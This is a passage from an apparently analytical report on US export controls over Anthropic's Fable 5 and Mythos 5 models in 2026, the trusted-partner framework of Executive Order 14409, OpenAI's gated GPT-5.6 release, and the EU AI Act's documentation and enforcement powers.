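2. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

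The regulation fits the order poorly because it applies to particular countries and a particular kind of user, while the order covered every foreign national. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported capabilities gave factual grounds for fears about foreign military intelligence, but it found no precedent for imposing a worldwide licence requirement on that basis.

A more basic difficulty is that the model's weights stay on the provider's servers. The industry had relied on three BIS advisory opinions, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, for the view that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress seems to have read the law the same way. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The bill would have little purpose if BIS already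 had that power.

Commerce could reply that neither opinion concerns a provider whose own software can do the work of an expert hacker. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, the 2009 opinion concerns data that a customer produces on a provider's computers, and the 2011 opinion concerns a provider's foreign IT staff.

Commerce could also cite the risk of distillation by foreign rivals, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. The regulations exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make object code controlled technology, the possibility of distillation should not make a chat with a model controlled technology either.

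Rozenshtein suggests a stronger theory. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helps someone build a cyber weapon might itself be technology, and the user clearly receives that answer. But this theory would justify controlling only dangerous answers. To restrict harmless ones too, such as a cake recipe, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate the two, and Commerce and Anthropic disagreed about whether they could.

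Commerce had its firmest legal ground for restricting the weights themselves, because anyone who has them has the whole model. A control on weights alone would have affected some of Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including people needed to repair the safeguards, but no ordinary customers, so it would have done the least about the jailbreak.

### Who could challenge the order

Anthropic could apply to BIS for licences, negotiate or sue. A lawsuit would have been difficult because the 2018 act exempts decisions made under it from the usual court review of federal agencies. A challenger generally has to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Anthropic complied, called the order a misunderstanding and negotiated.

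Legion LegalTech, a litigation software start-up and Anthropic customer, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order went beyond the export statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It asked the judge to vacate the order, but Commerce withdrew it a week later. Courts usually decline to rule on a withdrawn order, though Legion could argue that Commerce has kept open the option of reimposing it.

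On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, published by Rep. Liccardo's office as *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models could do the same things, when anyone had first warned Anthropic, and who would decide when to restore access. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency review and public notice process that section 4817 requires before the department identifies an emerging technology. They requested a reply by 26 June.

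In mid-July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, answered part of this at a hearing of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, according to S&P Global (2026). He said no interagency review had taken place and none was required, because BIS does not need other departments' agreement to send an "is informed" letter. That answer fits the military-intelligence regulation but does not clearly cover section 4817, the other ground in Lutnick's letter and the one the House members had asked about.

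Kessler would not confirm that Jassy had called the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said of the order, but on the government's evaluation of the risks. He named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, as the office that makes such assessments. Yet Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong. If CAISI already held that view on 12 June, it is hard to see how its evaluation supported the order, and if it reached that view later, the government issued the order before the relevant testing.

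### How access returned

Lutnick sent Anthropic three letters in June, and reporters obtained all of them.

| Date | Effect | How the contents became known |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Anthropic needs a licence before any foreign national may have either model | Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June |
| 26 June | No licence needed to give Mythos 5 to listed organisations, their foreign employees or Anthropic's own foreign staff | Semafor reported on it the same day |
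| 30 June | No licence needed for either model | Reuters saw the letter |

Between the second and third letters, the listed organisations could use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, while the public still could not use Fable 5. This makes sense if officials trusted the users they had selected more than they trusted the safeguards. Officials did not publish their grounds for selecting those users.

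The controls lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June, but Fable 5's users were without it for 19 days because Anthropic restored it on 1 July. News outlets and commentators use both figures for the length of the episode. Customers who bought Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft may have waited longer, since Anthropic promised only to restore those services as quickly as possible. Anthropic's foreign Mythos 5 partners were also still waiting for access when Fable 5 returned.

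Lutnick's last letter listed three conditions that Anthropic had agreed to meet. It would look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for these and future models, and report malicious activity (The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*). Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company did not keep its commitments, he added, according to DW. The condition about releases is the vaguest and may be the most important. It could mean that Anthropic will tell the government about a new model, or that it will wait for permission to release it. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, which sounds like licensing, although the executive order signed ten days before the shutdown had set up a voluntary system.

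Anthropic has publicly committed to giving the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, assigning technical staff to help the evaluators, reporting serious jailbreaks quickly, and providing computing for joint research. It also trained a new filter with the government's help, which it says blocks over 99% of attempts to use the method Amazon found. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

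### Emergency action or improvisation

Officials had reason to be alarmed on 12 June. A company with a large stake in Anthropic, and so little obvious reason to exaggerate, had reported a way around the safeguards of a public model. Anthropic itself considered the underlying system better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Nobody could yet be sure how much of that ability the jailbreak exposed. Ordinary rulemaking takes months, and a detailed public explanation might have shown attackers where to look. The government could reverse an outage, but it might not be able to undo the damage from an attack on a hospital or a power grid. Sacks said the jailbreak exposed something that worked as a cyber weapon, and he described the order as a reluctant last resort.

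Anthropic's later tests weaken this case. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws as Fable 5. All eight models Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration code, including its own weaker model Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself and wanted this result, and in its first statement it had mentioned the minor flaws but not the demonstration code. But Commerce could repeat the comparison, and if it is right, foreigners could get everything the order kept from them elsewhere. Because Anthropic ran the tests over the following two weeks, they bear more on whether the order should have lasted 18 days than on whether officials should have acted on the first evening.

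The fear of a jailbreak is a better reason for a short suspension than for the order Commerce wrote. An American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal, yet the order did not prohibit Americans from using Fable 5. It stopped all use only because Anthropic could not separate American users from foreign ones. The order also covered Mythos 5, though the reported jailbreak was of Fable 5, and it had no expiry date.

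Critics mostly objected to the lack of a process. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research organisation FAR.AI, told Axios that the government's approach felt "very ad hoc". Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States has no standard way to assess a security concern about a frontier model and no proportionate remedies, so officials turn to emergency controls and private pressure. According to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, the administration had a new voluntary framework for reviewing models but bypassed it and used the least accountable power it had.

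Anthropic agreed with the government in principle. Two days before the order, Amodei had called for mandatory testing by outside experts, and he thought the government should be able to block a model that posed unacceptable risks. But the company objected that such a power needs a statute, clear rules and technical evidence.

Some critics suspected a political motive, because Anthropic was still in court against the Pentagon. Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to expel the company, and the government reportedly did not plan similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. But the same month it asked OpenAI, without ordering it, to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group, which suggests that officials were worried about more than one company. Kessler linked the request and the order in July, when he told Congress that companies now know BIS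 has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary route.

### What users and allied governments could see

Even before the export controls, users had trouble seeing what Anthropic was doing with Fable 5. The company normally told them when a risky request fell back to Opus 4.8, but the Stimson Center notes that at launch it switched users to the weaker model without telling them if its system suspected distillation. After AI researchers protested, the company apologised and made the switch visible on 11 June. The next day both models became unavailable because of a letter that neither the company nor the government had published. Since July, a programmer whose harmless request triggers the new filter can see that Fable 5 has refused it, but not whether Anthropic or the Commerce Department wanted the filter to be so strict.

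Early in June, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos. The EU lost that access days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The US export control order treated allies and adversaries alike, although the regulation it was based on distinguishes between them. Access to Mythos 5 partly resumed on 26 June, but only for approved organisations, all of them American. French citizens working at an approved US bank could use the model, but the Banque de France could not.

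Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and that the episode showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty. Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models* reported that the Commission was still working out the practical consequences for European users. European leaders met Amodei and President Trump at the G7 summit in France the following week but did not discuss the order, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

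RUSI and Chatham House, both British institutes, criticised the US approach for different reasons. RUSI accepts that there are good arguments for giving the most capable models only to vetted users, but objects that a few people now decide who gets access as a matter of national security, on terms outsiders cannot see and with no clear recourse for those left out. Chatham House is more concerned with volatility. It argues that cutting off foreign safety institutes and allies weakens the evidence and cooperation governments would need in a shared crisis.

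Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, rejects the popular European view that Washington had used a kill switch against its allies. He thinks the order may have reflected a legitimate security concern or a disproportionate response to one, but was not a deliberate move against Europe. The models also became unavailable in the United States, which supports his view. This is limited reassurance to European governments, however, because they lose access even when they are not the target.

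European researchers disagreed about the remedy. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin wants Europe to build and run its own capable models, because Americans can turn theirs off at any time, sometimes for opaque reasons. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that Europe can compete with Mythos or Fable 5. He would secure access through contracts tied to data centre investment and backed by credible trade threats (The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*). No contract with Anthropic could have overridden the June order, so these threats would have to influence Washington within days to shorten a similar outage.

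## Executive Order 14409 and the trusted partner list

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order invites developers, on a voluntary basis, to show officials their most capable models before release and work with them to choose the first outside users. The administration says it completed the detailed framework by its August deadline. It went through the document with a group of large companies but did not publish it.

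### What section 3 provides

Most of the order is about defending computer networks, but Section 3 of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) deals with new models. It gave three departments 60 days to build a classified test and a voluntary framework for developers. The departments are the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA).

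The test measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", and officials also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. This wording leaves out other dangers, so a model that was good at designing pathogens but poor at breaking into computers would not be covered. The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director (who coordinates cybersecurity policy at the White House), the president's science adviser and CISA. It isn't quite clear whether this means setting the threshold, applying it to each model, or both, because the reference to a determination follows a clause about the threshold. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company has no guarantee of learning how its model did.

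The framework is supposed to let a developer do three things:

1. ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model;
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it "to other trusted partners", with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property;
3. work with the government to select the trusted partners who get early access, with the aim of promoting "secure innovation" and protecting critical infrastructure.

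The 30 days in the second item count back from the release to trusted partners, not from the release to the public. News reports usually describe the item as 30 days before release, which is easy to misread. If a developer plans to give a model to its partners on 1 October, officials can have it from 1 September. The order doesn't limit how long the partners then have the model to themselves, so a developer could finish the review on time and still keep the model from the public for months. The order also has no provision for what happens if officials are still testing on 1 October.

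The final clause of Section 3 states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause covers only that section, and the government keeps its powers under other laws. Commerce could therefore use export controls on Anthropic ten days later without contradicting the clause's wording. A later section states that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a hospital left off the list could not sue under the order.

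Section 2 of the order directed Homeland Security to issue directives and guidance within 30 days that would, among other things, "facilitate access" to security tools for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Those tools include covered frontier models "where appropriate". This is the closest the order comes to a selection criterion. The order does not specify how a rural hospital would apply, or whether the officials who choose partners under section 3 must give it any priority.

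In July the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, pointed out further gaps in the order, which does not define a covered frontier model and provides no new money. Developers may decline to take part, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks. The briefing also warned that federal systems holding sensitive details of several companies' models would attract attackers.

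### How the CAISI agreements differ

The government could already test some new models before release. Under earlier agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, access to their major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service, these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer.

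Under the testing agreements, CAISI's scientists examined a model, and the company decided when to release it and to whom. The order adds a secret threshold, a period reserved for the government and a government role in choosing customers. It also gives the central decision to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian standards body. Section 3 does not name CAISI, and the Commerce Department is only consulted, through the institute's director. In practice CAISI had a larger role than the text suggests, as its tests of Fable 5's safeguards showed.

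CAISI has since become less independent and much less public about its work. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing its assessments of models (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House. A month later, two unnamed former officials said that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. By then CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and had no permanent director. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

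Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise CAISI's findings or mute them to please the industry, while others thought that being close to the president could bring the centre money and prominence. CAISI's public reports had been one of the few ways outsiders could learn what official testers thought of a model. The centre stopped issuing them in the same summer that the government began using such judgements to decide who could have access to a model.

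### GPT-5.6, before the framework existed

OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6 in late June, about five weeks before the framework was due. It had been showing the model to officials for a month. The White House offices of the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser then asked the company to release it first to a small group of government-approved partners, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Sam Altman discussed the model with Howard Lutnick on 24 June. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it, a source told Axios.

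On 26 June OpenAI opened a limited preview of GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected the government to approve each customer or to limit it to so few customers.

OpenAI said publicly, in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, that it was starting with trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". But in a memo to employees, Altman wrote that the government was approving access customer by customer, according to Quartz (2026). If officials approved each customer, they could veto OpenAI's choice of companies rather than just be told about it. The memo seems more reliable, because Altman was explaining an unwelcome delay to his own staff and had little reason to exaggerate the government's role.

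Officials had a case for caution. The source told Axios that the government had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and OpenAI's results partly support that description. Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, was competitive with Mythos Preview on one hacking benchmark while producing about a third as much text. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore placed it below "Critical", the top risk level in its safety framework.

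The preview also restricted two cheaper versions, Terra and Luna, which is harder to explain. OpenAI describes Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5, a model it already sold, at half the price. All three versions improved at hacking when OpenAI let them reason for longer, so officials may have had a reason to include the cheaper two, or perhaps nobody considered treating them separately.

OpenAI objected but went along because it thought this was the quickest way to a general release. It wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", since it kept the best tools from developers, cyber defenders and partners abroad. David Sacks, who had defended the shutdown of Anthropic's models as a last resort, now warned that the country would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril" (Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026)).

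On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light for a broad launch", a line that the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* later quoted. The public release followed what De Mooy counts as two weeks of gated access. She notes that the government had no published criteria or defined timelines during this period. A company that wanted to become the twenty-first partner therefore had no published criteria to apply under and could not know whether to approach OpenAI or the White House.

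The term "trusted partners" has caused some confusion. OpenAI used it for its 20 companies, and Lutnick used it for the 100 or more institutions that could use Mythos 5 from the same day. Neither was a list under the executive order, because the framework did not exist yet. OpenAI's group came from a request that the company accepted, and Lutnick's came from a letter that relaxed an export control.

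### Gold Eagle

The order also called for a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws. AI tools can find the same flaw many times, so someone has to prevent duplicate work, confirm that the flaws are real and decide which to repair first. The White House launched the clearinghouse in mid-July under the name Gold Eagle.

The same week, CNBC reported that the administration was taking over deciding who could use frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, CNBC's two unnamed sources said that the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak, the companies' restricted programmes, would need explicit government approval. One source said that Gold Eagle would be the body in charge (Quartz, 2026). A White House official responded that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases"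 and that companies take part voluntarily.

CNBC's sources were talking about partner lists and the official was talking about releases, so both statements could be accurate. The official's denial is hard to reconcile, though, with Lutnick's claim two weeks earlier that his department had worked to approve Fable 5.

The text of the order gives the clearinghouse no say over access. It does give the clearinghouse a reason to want the names, because an office that coordinates the search for flaws needs to know who is searching. Officials who had the names might well have started to give opinions about them, and CNBC's sources could have been describing that.

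The companies' later publications support only a small part of the report. Anthropic acknowledges a government role only in its highest access tier, and OpenAI's published rules give officials no comparable role. If the government did approve every partner in July, either it had stopped doing so by autumn or the companies leave this approval out of their published rules.

### The framework of August

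On Monday 3 August a White House official said that the framework was complete, but would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. According to Politico, as cited by Fortune (2026), the three companies submitted edits in late July. The official said the administration was dealing with "many more" companies than these, and would not necessarily "broadcast" something just because it was unclassified.

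That remark seems to be a concession that at least part of the framework is not classified, which matters for the argument about secrecy. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework.

The next day, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies reviewed the framework at the White House. They agreed to the arrangement, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). Three sources told Axios that the administration did not plan to publish the framework (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

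What outsiders know of the contents comes from leaks, chiefly Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relied on unnamed people briefed on the meetings. They gave this account:

- A covered frontier model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework has no clear definition of "state of the art" or "national security risk".
- Open models are excluded, and nothing in the framework restricts them once a developer has released them.
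- During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who gains access to it. "Employees" have limited access.
- Officials from various parts of the administration carry out the review, instead of a single office.
- Companies should submit models that are close to release, and not early versions.

If the leaked definition is accurate, it differs from the order's. The order sets a threshold of cyber capability that can be measured, at least in secret. The leaked phrase, "national security risks", is broader and could include biological weapons. The order also makes no distinction between open and closed models. The sources may have been summarising loosely, or the framework may use both tests.

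Nolan takes Axios' line about employees to mean that a company's own staff could hardly use their new model while the government examined it. But the line could equally refer to federal employees, since the order called for insider-risk protections to accompany the government's access.

Companies that make open models worry about their exclusion from the review, because customers may come to prefer closed models that have been through it and look "government-approved". Some told Nolan they didn't know whether they could submit a model if they wanted to. The exclusion also covers the models that most worry the US government, the open releases from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, although those companies probably wouldn't have volunteered them anyway.

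### Becoming a trusted partner

Axios expected the framework to include the trusted partners. The leaks did not name any, and it remained unclear whether a foreign government could be one. The European Union declined to comment to Axios, and Britain did not respond.

Membership may be among the most sought-after privileges in corporate America, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*, but people outside the administration could not explain how the programme works. The American hospital group from the first section would like to know where to apply, which office decides and what evidence it needs. By the autumn, it could find answers to most of these questions for Anthropic's and OpenAI's own programmes, but not for the government's.

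More than two months after the August meeting, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. By early December, no news had appeared that the framework or a list of partners had been published. On 3 December officials met Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, but according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they discussed a different agreement, the White House Accord of September.

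The government has not published the threshold or a list of covered models either. Anyone who wants to know whether a model released since August went through the review has to rely on the developer or on another leak.

In November the administration replaced Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, with Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Cairncross had implemented the order and led one of the two offices that asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. When most of a process consists of requests and telephone calls, a new official can change it a great deal without amending anything, and companies not included in those exchanges would be the last to notice.

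### Who wants it published

On 4 August, the day of the White House meeting, Democratic senators Mark Warner, Kirsten Gillibrand, Chris Coons, Mark Kelly and Adam Schiff released a letter about the administration's handling of frontier models (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2026). Warner is vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, whose members regularly read classified material. He was asking for basic information in public, which suggests that he had not obtained it in private.

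The senators did not object to reviewing models, but they wanted Congress to write the rules into a "public, durable, and technically grounded" statutory framework (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026)). They also argued that secrecy hurts American companies, because foreign customers will hesitate to depend on a model that a "black-box" government process can take away. They cited a blacklisted Chinese developer whose share price nearly doubled while Anthropic was under export controls, according to CyberScoop. The increase is weak evidence by itself, because Chinese models were also improving quickly that summer.

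In September, more than 25 organisations from left and right asked the president to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the effort (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). In their letter, the organisations accept that there may be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions (ARI, 2026, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*). Part of the complaint is about competition, because the administration had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of its preview, which let the biggest laboratories plan around rules their competitors had not read.

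Others on both sides of politics dislike the arrangement for reasons that publication would not cure. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Fortune that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", more arbitrary than anything under Biden. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, wants a civilian agency to do the work, where people can see and question it. (She is a sponsor of one of several bills on the subject.)

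### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the United States now has a licensing system for AI models in practice, meaning that a company needs the government's permission before it can sell one. The administration sets the standards a model must meet and decides who can have it early and when the public can have it. The Center concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but thinks that together they do. It also thinks that the export controls on Anthropic serve as an implicit threat to any developer that declines a request.

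The threat is fairly easy to document. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after the government had taken a competitor's best models off the market. Kessler, whose bureau runs the export controls, also linked the two events before Congress in July. OpenAI said it had acted voluntarily in its preview, which Fortune (2026) contrasts with Anthropic's case. The decision was legally voluntary, but OpenAI had a good idea of what might happen if it refused.

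The argument has two problems. First, no company is publicly known to have refused such a request and released its model anyway, so the central claim is untested. If one had, the administration might have objected but taken no action. Second, if the leaks are right, a developer can avoid the framework entirely by publishing a model's weights. That would be odd for a licensing system, since a published model is the only kind the government can never recall.

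The Center's description is nevertheless close to the facts for GPT-5.6. OpenAI wanted to sell a finished product, officials asked it to wait, and it launched broadly after they agreed. OpenAI would probably have been better off under an ordinary licensing system, where applicants can usually read the standard, expect an answer by a certain date and appeal against a refusal. De Mooy points out that the executive order alone gives the government no authority to compel anyone, so OpenAI had no formal refusal to appeal against.

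### What has to stay secret

There is good reason to classify the test, and few of the critics want to see its exercises. If the NSA published the exercises, developers could train their models on them, deliberately or not, and the results would no longer mean much. The exercises might also show foreign governments which kinds of attack the agency knows how to carry out.

De Mooy proposes separating what is public from what is classified, as export-control officials have done for decades. They publish a threshold, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a processor, so that a company can work out its duties, while keeping the government's methods of assessment classified. The administration could likewise publish the kinds of hacking ability that lead to a review, the standard of evidence and the steps by which the NSA director decides. A developer should be able to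 predict before it finishes training a model whether the government will want to see it.

The analogy is imperfect because an engineer chooses the length of a key, whereas a developer finds out how well a model can hack only by testing it. The usual substitute is the amount of computing used in training, which developers know in advance. An earlier federal threshold was 10²⁶ operations, and the EU uses 10²⁵. De Mooy lists several weaknesses of this measure. A company can keep just below the threshold, better algorithms get more ability out of the same computing, and further training afterwards can add dangerous skills at little cost. She would still use a number as a first screen, followed by proper tests.

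A published description of dangerous abilities would be less precise than a number but still useful, and it need not help attackers much. OpenAI said publicly that Sol was below the Critical level because it found browser bugs but did not turn them into a complete attack. If a company can explain its own classification this way, the NSA could probably give a similar explanation.

Deadlines are even easier to disclose, because knowing that a review lasts at most 30 days, when the clock starts, or what grounds justify an extension would not help anyone attack a power grid. De Mooy wants developers to be free to release a model when the time runs out, unless officials invoke a specific legal power and give their reasons. She also wants every review to end in one of a few defined results, with a written explanation that the developer can challenge before another authority. The public would get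 prompt notice of any restriction, and yearly figures on how many models the government had reviewed, how long it took and what it decided.

The administration could reasonably defend revising the rules often, because it had 60 days to design something without precedent, models change every few months, and fixed rules published in August might have been wrong by October. This need to experiment is a weaker reason for hiding the rules, because the administration gave the same unfinished rules to the companies with the largest commercial interest in them.

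The partners' names and the criteria for choosing them are more sensitive, since thieves and impostors could use them. But the Center for American Progress fears that an administration could abuse a list that no outsider can see. In one of its hypothetical examples, officials make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. In another, a president approves a model from a company in which his family has invested and delays a competitor's. The Center does not report that either has happened, and no public evidence suggests that party loyalty decided any of the choices so far.

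In the election example, an official could defend giving a defensive tool to either party's committee, because hackers have an obvious interest in both. Giving it to only one would be favouritism, but only someone with the names of those accepted and those refused could notice. Published criteria would not reveal it, and a published list of members would leave out those refused. A few cleared members of Congress from both parties could read both lists in confidence, and the administration has not yet explained how that would harm security.

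## The European Union's AI Act and its request for Mythos

The European Union's rules are in a published law, the AI Act, whereas the US government kept its August framework for new models private. Anyone can therefore read what the Act requires providers to record, which officials may see it and what those officials can do. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them a year later. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, when the duties applied but the Commission could not yet enforce them. EU officials then spent months trying to get access to the model.

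### What providers must record

The Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, according to Slaughter and May's *EU AI Act provider briefing* (2026). The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, requires a provider to write technical documentation for its model and keep it up to date. The provider does not have to publish this documentation, but must give it on request to a national authority or to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

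Annex XI of the Act sets the minimum contents of the technical documentation. SpringLex's copy, *Annex 11*, lists the acceptable use policies, the release date, the methods of distribution and the licence, along with technical facts such as the number of parameters. Providers must supply these details "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)*. Officials could therefore expect a fuller account of distribution for a model that breaks into corporate networks than for a small one that summarises emails.

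A provider must also give information about the model to companies that intend to build it into their own AI systems, such as a firm that writes hospital software. The European Commission's *Annex XII* repeats the items on use policies, distribution and licence, and adds practical details such as the maximum length of an input. Providers may protect their trade secrets when sharing this information. Read literally, "intend to integrate" could include a firm that the provider has refused access but that still wants to use the model. That firm would be entitled only to a description of the model.

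| Information | AI Office and national authorities | Companies building on the model | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use policies, distribution methods, licence | On request | Yes | Not required |
| Testing process and evaluation results | On request | Not required | Not required |
| Training data | On request | Type and origin, where applicable | Summary |
| Reasons for admitting or refusing a customer | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

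Developers of open-source models are exempt from the duties in the first two columns, unless the model poses what the Act calls a systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when a provider has used more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model, and the Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, according to the Commission guidelines reproduced by PPC Land (2025). Providers of these models must also test them for weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS sees little doubt that Mythos belongs in this class.

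### What the Commission can demand

The Commission's powers range from requesting information to taking a model off the market. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can require a provider to hand over its documentation and "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline.

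If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. *Article 92* of the Act lets the Commission appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. Before an evaluation, the AI Office must consult the board of member state representatives.

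According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can then tell a provider to comply with its duties, or to reduce a risk when an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It can also tell the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Fines under Article 101 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission can fine a provider for ignoring a request for information, giving a misleading answer or obstructing an evaluation, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

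The AI Office had been holding "technical compliance dialogues" with providers for a year before August 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes these dialogues as the first tool of choice. The formal powers are for cases where the dialogues are not sufficient. Officials may therefore know a good deal about a provider without any public record that they asked.

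Article 53 applies the Act's general duty of confidentiality to any documentation a provider hands over, including trade secrets. Providers send their documents through EU SEND, a secure platform described in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of GPAI models*. These arrangements partly match the confidential record with a public summary that Rosenbacke and colleagues favour. But the summary that Article 53 requires is about training data, and providers need not publish one about access.

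A provider can contest a measure. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* points to rights in the EU's general law on product safety, including a statement of reasons and normally a chance to respond before the measure is taken. Customers have fewer rights, though according to Mondaq, a company that builds on a model can complain to the AI Office that the provider has broken the Act, for example by withholding documentation. Refusing to supply the model would not by itself be a breach, because none of these provisions requires a provider to supply anyone.

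### The Code of Practice

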